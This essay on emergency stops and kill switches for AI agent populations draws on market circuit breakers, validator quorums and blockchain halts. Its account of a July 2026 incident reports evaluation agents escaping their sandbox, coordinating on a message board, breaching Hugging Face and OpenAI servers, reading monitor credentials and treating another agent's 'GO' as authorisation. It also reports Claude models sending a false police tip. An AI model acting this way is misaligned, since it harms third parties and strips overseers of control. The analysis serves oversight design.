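Each boundary comes from comparing the extra cost of a stronger measure with the extra harm it prevents. Compared with pausing only the suspect teams, a full stop adds $400,000 to the cost of a mistake and prevents another $300,000 of harm, so the boundary is 400/(400 + 300), or 57%. If a full stop were the only measure available, it would be the right choice from 33% upwards. Having milder measures available therefore raises the level of evidence needed for a full stop and lowers the level needed to act at all.

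Suppose the first alarm puts the probability of danger at 8.7%. The operator slows the agents, freezes new starts and consults a second detector of the same quality. If the second detector also sounds an alarm, the probability rises to 90% and the operator stops all the agents. If it stays quiet, the probability falls to about 0.5% and the operator lifts the restrictions. These figures assume that the detectors err independently, which they won't if both read the same faulty log.

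Moving through the tiers takes time, so a tiered approach suits dangers that grow slowly. Slowing an agent that is about to delete a database only postpones the deletion. The first tier has to block actions that nobody can undo.

### Automatic action and human confirmation

A person may recognise that an alarm has a harmless cause but needs minutes to respond, whereas a program can act within milliseconds. Tomašev and colleagues would allow automated safety systems to interrupt agents because these systems can react faster than people can. They also doubt that human checks alone will be enough, since a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or generate more activity than they could review.

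Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the real dangers and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. Suppose also that 10% of the preventable harm happens during the review unless the agents are already paused, and that a pause lasting as long as the review costs a tenth as much as a full wrongful stop. The table compares the options by their net benefit over the same 100,000 days, in multiples of C.

| Net harm a rightful stop prevents | Program stops the agents | Person confirms first | Program pauses, then a person decides |
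|---|---|---|---|
| 20C | 901 | 1,489 | 1,565 |
| 100C | 8,501 | 7,645 | 8,405 |
| 1,000C | 94,001 | 76,900 | 85,355 |

In every row, pausing first is better than waiting for confirmation. It is also better than a fully automatic stop when the potential harm is moderate, because the reviewer cuts the number of lasting wrongful stops from 999 to 50. When the potential harm is very large, the fully automatic stop is best, because the reviewer would mistakenly release the agents on nine or ten of the 95 dangerous days that the detector caught, and each of those errors would do more harm than all the wrongful stops combined.

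In the invented shop, an automatic pause at 14:02 would have limited the damage to about 600 refunds instead of 2,100. Under OpenAI's 30-minute limit for identifying a false alarm, people still act first, but their uncertainty can't delay the pause indefinitely.

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic and manual halts side by side. When US share prices plunged in March 2020, automatic messages halted trading in more than 9,000 securities. The futures exchange CME didn't receive those messages, so its staff listened for the halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from investment firms, this took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. The staff had seen prices approaching the threshold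 and joined the call before each halt, so an engineer who first has to wake up and open a laptop would take longer.

### Alarm fatigue

The detector in the first example would sound about four times a year, but only about one alarm every three years would be real. Twenty such detectors would produce 73 false alarms a year. An engineer who dismissed every alarm from the first detector without looking would be right 91% of the time, and so would learn a bad habit. The staff at the La Porte chemical plant had a similar habit when they explained away the high-pressure alarms.

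Fatigue makes a detector less useful even if the detector itself hasn't changed. If the engineer comes to ignore a third of the alarms, the share of dangerous days on which anyone responds falls from 95% to 63%. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the attention it takes away from later ones. An attacker could also set off false alarms to wear the staff down.

One remedy is to let software respond to weak evidence with reversible measures that cause little disruption, and to call a person only when the probability of danger crosses a higher threshold. The operator should also record the cause of every alarm, so that staff know how often alarms are real and can estimate the base rate better. Rehearsals keep people practised between real events. For example, US exchanges and the services that distribute their prices test the market-wide trading halt four times a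 year.

Many people now doubt the "sidecar", a safeguard in South Korea's stock market, because it goes off so often. It suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes when the price of share-index futures moves by at least 5% and stays there for a minute. By late September 2026, it had gone off 49 times that year on the main Kospi market, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) notes that the rule dates from 2001, before fast algorithmic trading became common, and that it can't distinguish a real threat to the market from the temporary effect of one large trade. Korea JoongAng Daily's July editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argued that the sidecar may even amplify price swings, because orders pile up during the five minutes and then reach the market all at once.

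### Evidence from stock-market circuit breakers

A stock market circuit breaker halts all trading when prices fall by a set percentage. Decades of use make it the best-tested example of an automatic emergency stop, although *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) still describes circuit breakers as poorly understood. US exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, and have since both raised and lowered the thresholds.

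| Rules approved | Falls that trigger a halt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | No halts; the industry came to consider the thresholds too high |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Both halts on 27 October 1997; the industry judged the thresholds too low |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | No halt on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes |
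| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500, a broader index | Four halts in March 2020, all at 7% |

The first halt in 1997 came after a fall of only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and staff at the US securities regulator found little evidence that the market needed a halt. The limit was set in points, and share prices had risen so much that it had become a small percentage of the market's level. An alarm set at a fixed increase in the number of agents would also become more sensitive as the population grew. For example, an alarm set at 200 extra agents requires a 20% rise when 1,000 are running, but only a 2% rise when 10,000 are.

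Under the current rules, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends it for the day. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 7% falls halted trading on four days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
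| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did become steadier after trading resumed, but nobody can observe how they would have moved without a halt, and the exchanges were assessing their own mechanism. The finance professor Hui Chen found no obvious signs of malfunction in the market as prices neared the threshold. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he said the market would probably have been fine without the halts. He recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone.

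China's experience with circuit breakers was worse. From the start of January 2016, a rise or fall of 5% in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. The breaker halted trading on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, when the market closed after half an hour, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The German broadcaster DW reported that prices on 7 January reached the 7% limit one minute after the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

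One explanation is the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt may fear being stuck with their shares and sell while they can, which pushes prices towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare markets with and without a breaker, and found that the breaker made prices more volatile as they approached the threshold. In S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, they found that volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely as the threshold drew nearer, as the model predicted.

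Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found instead that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It based this partly on prices continuing to fall past 7% after trading resumed, which is weak evidence because the magnet effect concerns the minutes before a halt, and on 16 March the market had been open for only one second when trading halted. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached.

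The futures data cover far more trading than the four halts, but a market that has fallen 6% would be turbulent even without a breaker, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect the breaker causes. The case against placing thresholds close together is stronger. China's were two percentage points apart. In the United States in 1997, the second halt came 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the industry suspected that the narrow gap between thresholds had added to the selling. The current US gap is six points, and no fall in March 2020 reached the second threshold.

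Chen also advises setting the threshold in relation to a market's normal volatility. South Korea's circuit breaker requires a fall of 8%, slightly more than the American one, yet on 6 November 2026 it halted the Kospi for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026) or the eleventh (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Kospi tracks U.S. stocks to tank nearly 9% after opening*). The S&P 500 had fallen 4.36% the day before, well short of the level that triggers a halt. Similarly, 150 new agents an hour may be alarming in an accounts department but ordinary in a software company.

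### Where the comparison with agents fails

US exchanges can agree on when to halt trading because they all use the same index, which its publisher recalculates every second. There is no such index for agents. Each operator sees only its own population, and the available measurements, such as the spawn rate or the traffic between agents, indicate harm much less directly than a price index indicates a market decline.

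A market can reopen automatically after 15 minutes because the pause gives people time to learn more and reconsider, but a faulty program will usually repeat the fault when it restarts. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore allow full operation to resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They also ask for a safe way to resume when the stop proves unwarranted, since an agent that is restarted without care might send the same payment twice.

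The magnet effect depends on traders who know the threshold and have money at stake. Most agents have no comparable reason to hurry, but their users might. If customers of a payment service expected a shutdown, they could rush to submit their transfers, and the extra traffic could set off the alarm. A capable agent might also act to prevent the shutdown.

Markets can also reverse some of what happens after a halt. In March 2020, US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. But an operator can't recall an email an agent has sent or restore a file that has no backup. Wrongful stops also have different consequences. After a 15-minute halt, investors still own the same shares, but a hospital that loses its scheduling agents for 15 minutes may have patients waiting because nobody has assigned them an operating theatre.

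## Operator kill switches

The operator is usually the first party that can stop its agents, because it controls their programs and accounts. An operator kill switch is any control that lets the operator stop them, from a pause button beside one task to a command that ends every run of a model. Its designers have to decide who may use it, how much it stops each time, how the system verifies the order, and what happens if nobody responds to an alarm.

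### Who may stop what

A shutdown order can cover one session, one agent, a group of agents or a whole account. Wider orders also halt more work by agents that aren't faulty, so it makes sense to let many people stop a single session and fewer people issue wider orders. One way to divide the authority is as follows.

| Scope | What halts | Who may order it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One task | The user, or an automatic monitor | The agent's other tasks |
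| Agent | Every task under one identity | The agent's owner | Its sub-agents and copies |
| Group | All agents on one job or of one type | The engineer on duty | Agents elsewhere that share the group's files |
| Account or model | Everything the account or model runs | Security staff or senior managers | Work already handed to other companies |

Software already handles some of the narrowest stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of the Astra models customers use and halts tasks that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

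Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one because the operator must be able to tell its agents apart. Many of OpenAI's research agents used to share one credential for an internal service. Revoking a shared credential cuts off every agent that uses it, and sharing makes it harder to tell from the logs which agent did what. In August 2026, OpenAI was developing a tool to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

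### The July 2026 incident

That summer, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models with reduced safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some set up a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

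Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' conduct for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in experiments that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attackers were a small minority of the agents under test, so anyone who wanted to stop only them would first have had to identify them.

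OpenAI had earlier warnings, according to its technical report of 26 August 2026. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an earlier message board and that agents had internet access they shouldn't have had. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

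Agent activity then overloaded an internal service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although people elsewhere in the company had seen it twice. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

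At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Over the next two days, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating security signals that its anomaly detection system had separated from routine noise using a language model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff closed the flaws, removed the attacker from the affected systems, rebuilt servers and replaced stolen credentials, without knowing who ran the agents or which model powered them. Commercial models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's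 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents at their source and had no operator to contact. It is unclear how much its defence helped end the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards.

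Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its data had been affected. The two companies were in contact for three more days before either realised that OpenAI could have stopped the agents.

Meanwhile the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
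| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server underneath their test environment |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the first stop came five hours and 34 minutes later. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

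On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

Ending the activity completely took longer. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found another version from the same family and shut that down too.

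### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. A low-compute detector continuously checks the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams may end the activity at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

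Under stopping by default, agents stop unless staff decide to keep them running. When a stop needs approval, agents keep running while staff are unsure or absent. Suppose, as an invented example, that when the danger is real, staff recognise it 60% of the time, remain unsure 25% of the time, fail to answer 10% of the time and wrongly dismiss the alarm 5% of the time. The agents would then stop in 60% of real emergencies if a stop needs approval, and in 95% if they stop by default.

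| Response to a real danger | Share of cases | Stop needs approval | Staff must pause unless the alarm is false | Software pauses at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise it | 60% | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Staff remain unsure | 25% | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Nobody answers | 10% | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Staff wrongly dismiss it | 5% | Continues | Continues | Continues |
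| **Dangers stopped** | | **60%** | **85%** | **95%** |

OpenAI's August procedure belongs in the 85% column because it relies on a person to carry out the pause. The company was still building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal. With a stronger default, more false alarms interrupt work, which is a reason to reserve it for severe alerts.

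The August procedure also lets staff continue a run after a severe alert only if the alert was a false alarm. On 27 June, staff answered the alert, found that the activity was real and judged that it didn't justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still writing the framework for assigning severity.

The deadline would have been fast enough at some moments in July and too slow at others. If it had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, or by 13:03 if the page had taken its full half hour. Both times are more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. On 11 July, however, working credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. A page triggered by the breach could have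 arrived after the credentials appeared.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, leaving enough time for a 30-minute decision. The company had similar monitors before the incident but didn't run them on these evaluations.

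The estimate is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI alone, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in its report. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour in past runs, so a different kind of incident might be harder to catch. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate. Paging someone also doesn't guarantee that they will stop the agents, as the alert of 27 June showed.

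OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, it requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools.

### When people don't press the button

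The riders who walked past the trapped man at Davis station did not need permission to press the escalator's stop button. But none of them was assigned to watch the escalator, and each could assume that someone else would act.

Airline pilots are responsible for breaking off an unstable landing approach and trying again. They are trained to do so, and airlines generally have a written rule requiring it, but pilots still tend to carry on. An approach is unstable if, at a set height above the runway, the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, has estimated that crews break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a safe landing, which makes the rule look overcautious, while breaking off takes time and uses fuel.

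An engineer who lets a suspicious run finish and sees no harm is reassured, but personal experience is a poor guide to whether the threshold for pausing agents is right. If one ignored alarm in 10,000 led to a disaster, someone could ignore 1,000 alarms and still have a 90% chance of never seeing a disaster. Many airlines promise not to punish a crew for breaking off a landing approach, and an operator could make the same promise to anyone who pauses agents in good faith.

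A default stop helps when people hesitate, but not when they confidently dismiss a real alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but the procedure it published in August doesn't require a second person to review a decision to dismiss an alarm as false. Such a review would make most sense for severe alerts, where it could take place while the agents are paused.

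### Orders from the wrong person

A kill switch that is easy to trigger is also easier to misuse. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documented an agent that was fooled by a stranger who changed their display name to pose as its owner. If the stranger could have ordered only a pause, the real owner could have checked the order and resumed the agent. Deleting files or appointing a new administrator is harder to undo, because the files may be gone for good and the new administrator can lock the owner out.

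A system should therefore require stronger proof of identity for orders that could do more harm if they were false. A normal login might be enough to pause one session. Pausing a group could require a second proof, such as a code from a hardware key. The operator could require two people to approve deleting data, transferring control or restarting after an emergency. An emergency pause should not require two people if one of them might be asleep when it is needed.

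The order should also go to the program that runs the agent, through a channel the agent can't use. A model that receives the order as text has to judge who sent it, and this kind of judgement failed in the July incident. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An agent also complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. A stop order sent as a message could likewise be forged or ignored.

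Keeping the kill switch's credentials separate matters for the same reason. By the afternoon of 19 July, the agents had read credentials for the tool monitoring them. An operator that stores its kill switch credentials with all its others could lose control of the switch during an emergency.

### Pauses that operators chose

Operators can also pause work before they have proof that any particular agent is dangerous. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume.

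Astra, which OpenAI said had played no part in the attack, was a second reason for caution. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

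Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed it to a pause at that level. A commitment made in advance gives staff a reason to stop before they start arguing about the cost, but the company can still withdraw it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a comparable promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

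Anthropic has paused work several times. After OpenAI's disclosure, it began reviewing its cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic restarted the evaluations after adding safeguards, including a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

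A pause that covered only cyber evaluations missed problems elsewhere. On 18 July, five days before the pause, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police flagged the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until 28 September, 72 days later, so it had no reason to stop anything in response before then. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the police department calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

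In October, after finding more such cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. Cutting off the internet limits the damage agents can do without reducing how many run, so most testing can continue. This is less disruptive than a full stop, so it is easier for an operator to choose and keep in place.

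### What the operator knows and what it stands to lose

An operator knows more about its agents than anyone else does. OpenAI had the logs and knew which evaluations were running, while Hugging Face couldn't tell which model it was facing. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. An outsider with 30 minutes to decide on a shutdown would be very unlikely to understand a similar incident.

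But the operator also pays for the stop, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the agents keep running. Suppose a pause would cost the operator $200,000 and prevent $5 million of harm if the alarm is right. Under the stopping rule, the operator should pause when the probability of danger exceeds 3.8%. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through compensation and lost business, pausing is in its own interest only when that probability exceeds 29%. A self-interested operator would therefore keep the agents running after an alarm with a 10% chance of being right.

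A company that pauses also risks losing ground to rivals that continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

It is unknown whether commercial interest influenced the decision of 27 June. The run involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so stopping it would have delayed research but not reduced immediate sales. OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons, and the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for leaving out employees' reasoning. The terms of the METR inquiry excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI's wording varies on how serious the lapse was. It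 wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post of the same day that they "should have".

Companies do sometimes stop even when it sets them back. OpenAI's pauses delayed its most important research, and in April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month to repair them. In both cases, though, the company chose when to stop and when to resume. Outside pressure can make an operator more willing to pause by making it bear more of the harm. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the operator in the example expected to pay for 60% of the harm instead of 10%, its threshold would fall from 29% to about 6%, and it would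 pause at the 10% alarm.

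## Validator alerts

An operator may have reasons to delay stopping its agents, but validators can also raise the alarm. Validators include independent monitors, outside evaluators, cloud providers and people whose systems the agents have entered. On a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers maintain together, the validators are the computers that approve transactions.

### What validators may do

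A validator can have up to three powers. The first is to notify the operator, who decides how to respond. The second is to freeze the agents for a short, fixed time, after which they resume unless someone extends the halt. The third is to force a reduction by ending agents or keeping them stopped, even when the operator objects. As with an operator's graduated responses, each stronger power should require stronger evidence.

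For AI agents, the powers are currently distributed as follows.

| Party | Notify | Freeze | Force a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Yes, about what the operator lets it see | No | No |
| Cloud or model provider | Yes | Yes, by suspending an account | Only for agents that use its service |
| Affected third party | Yes, if it can find the operator | Only on its own systems | No |
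| Independent panel that votes | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |

In the July 2026 incident, METR could investigate only after the attack was over, and Hugging Face could block the agents only on its own servers. A cloud provider can do more because it controls the customer's account, and standard contracts usually let it suspend a customer who endangers others. But it also earns money from that customer, and it typically sees how much computing power the agents use, not what they are doing.

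No known outside panel has the power to stop another company's agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent bodies with authority to monitor markets of agents, investigate incidents and intervene. Certified professionals would staff these bodies and use certified software to keep up with the volume of activity. Reid and colleagues asked who could act on each risk they studied, and for some risks they found nobody.

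### How a quorum works

A quorum is the minimum number of validators that must agree before an alert takes effect. Suppose five validators check the same population every hour. Each raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no danger and detects 90% of real dangers. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one validator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If the quorum is three, a false stop requires three, four or five validators to be wrong at once. There are ten ways to choose three validators out of five, and five ways to choose four, so the probability is

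10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985,

or about one in 100,000 checks. The same sum with 0.9 in place of 0.01, and 0.1 in place of 0.99, gives the chance of detecting a real danger, which is 99.1%. The panel is therefore better than any of its members on both counts.

| Quorum | False alarms | False alarms with hourly checks | Dangers detected | Detected if one validator is absent | Detected if two are absent |
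|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 20 checks | More than one a day | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,020 | One every six weeks | 99.95% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 101,500 | One every 12 years | 99.1% | 94.8% | 72.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | One every 2,300 years | 91.9% | 65.6% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | One every million years | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

A high quorum almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets a few validators block a needed stop. If four of five must agree, any two who are asleep, offline or bribed to stay silent can prevent a stop, and if all five must agree, any one can. In general, when k of n validators must agree, n − k + 1 can block a stop and k can force one.

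Bribery can also cause false stops. With a quorum of three, if two corrupt validators always raise the alarm, one mistaken alarm from an honest validator is enough to trigger a shutdown. One of the three honest validators makes this mistake in 3% of checks, which causes about five false stops a week.

The three powers can have different quorums. One alert could notify the operator, two could freeze the agents for 15 minutes, and three could force a reduction. A mistaken freeze would then occur about every six weeks, which most operators could tolerate. Even with two validators absent, the panel would freeze the agents in 97% of cases of real danger, giving it time to reach the absent validators.

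### When validators make the same mistakes

If all five validators run the same model on the same data, they will make the same errors. Whatever the quorum, the panel then has the same false-alarm rate (1%) and detection rate (90%) as a single validator.

Partial overlap also removes most of the gain. In a simple model, the five validators return one shared verdict in some fraction of checks and judge independently in the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two validators' errors. The next table keeps the quorum at three, and its last column assumes danger is present in one in 1,000 checks.

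| Correlation of errors | False alarms | Dangers detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 101,500 checks | 99.1% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 990 | 98.2% | 49% |
| 0.21 | 1 in 470 | 97.2% | 32% |
| 0.56 | 1 in 180 | 94.0% | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 1 in 100 | 90.0% | 8% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes false alarms about 100 times as frequent. The values 0.21 and 0.56 come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested language models on choosing the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the average was 0.56. Each of these three was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

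A standard formula gives the effective number of independent votes among n judges with average correlation r as n/(1 + (n − 1)r). By this measure, the ten small models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models to about 1.4.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were weaker and made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

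Kohli (2026) reached a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and an average group of five was worth 2.0. The models' majority vote was right on 72% of 1,000 items, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap.

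Neither experiment tested monitors of running agents, and judges may share more errors on ambiguous sentences than on, say, fraudulent refunds. Still, an operator has no reason to assume that monitors' errors are independent without measuring them. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share.

Validators are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. In the invented online shop, one validator could read the agents' logs, another could count new agents at the cloud provider, and a third could compare refunds with orders at the payment company. A faulty log would then mislead only one validator. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect their layers of protection to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

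### Blockchain halts and freezes

Blockchain validators have already used emergency powers when large sums were at stake. On 6 October 2022, an attacker used a forged proof to withdraw 2 million units of the cryptocurrency BNB, worth about $566 million, from a bridge that moves assets between two blockchains. According to Fortune (2022), Changpeng Zhao, then chief executive of the crypto exchange Binance, announced that he and his colleagues had asked all BNB Smart Chain validators to suspend the chain temporarily.

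BNB Chain (2022) explained that its team had to contact validators one by one to halt the chain, which took time because there were 26 active validators, and 44 in total, in different time zones. Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance* reported that 19 of the 26 joined the halt and put the final loss at about $100 million. BNB Chain itself estimated that $70 million to $80 million had left the chain, according to Blockworks' *Binance’s Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain*. By either figure, the halt kept more than 80% of the stolen money from leaving the chain. The chain resumed hours later, after validators installed an update.

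BNB Chain presented the halt as a rescue by its community. Blockworks countered that the ability to halt the chain this way called its decentralisation into question. Both readings rest on the small number of validators. A team can telephone 26 validators in an emergency, but not the thousands that run Bitcoin or Ethereum. The small number lets the group act quickly, but also makes it possible for one company to influence it.

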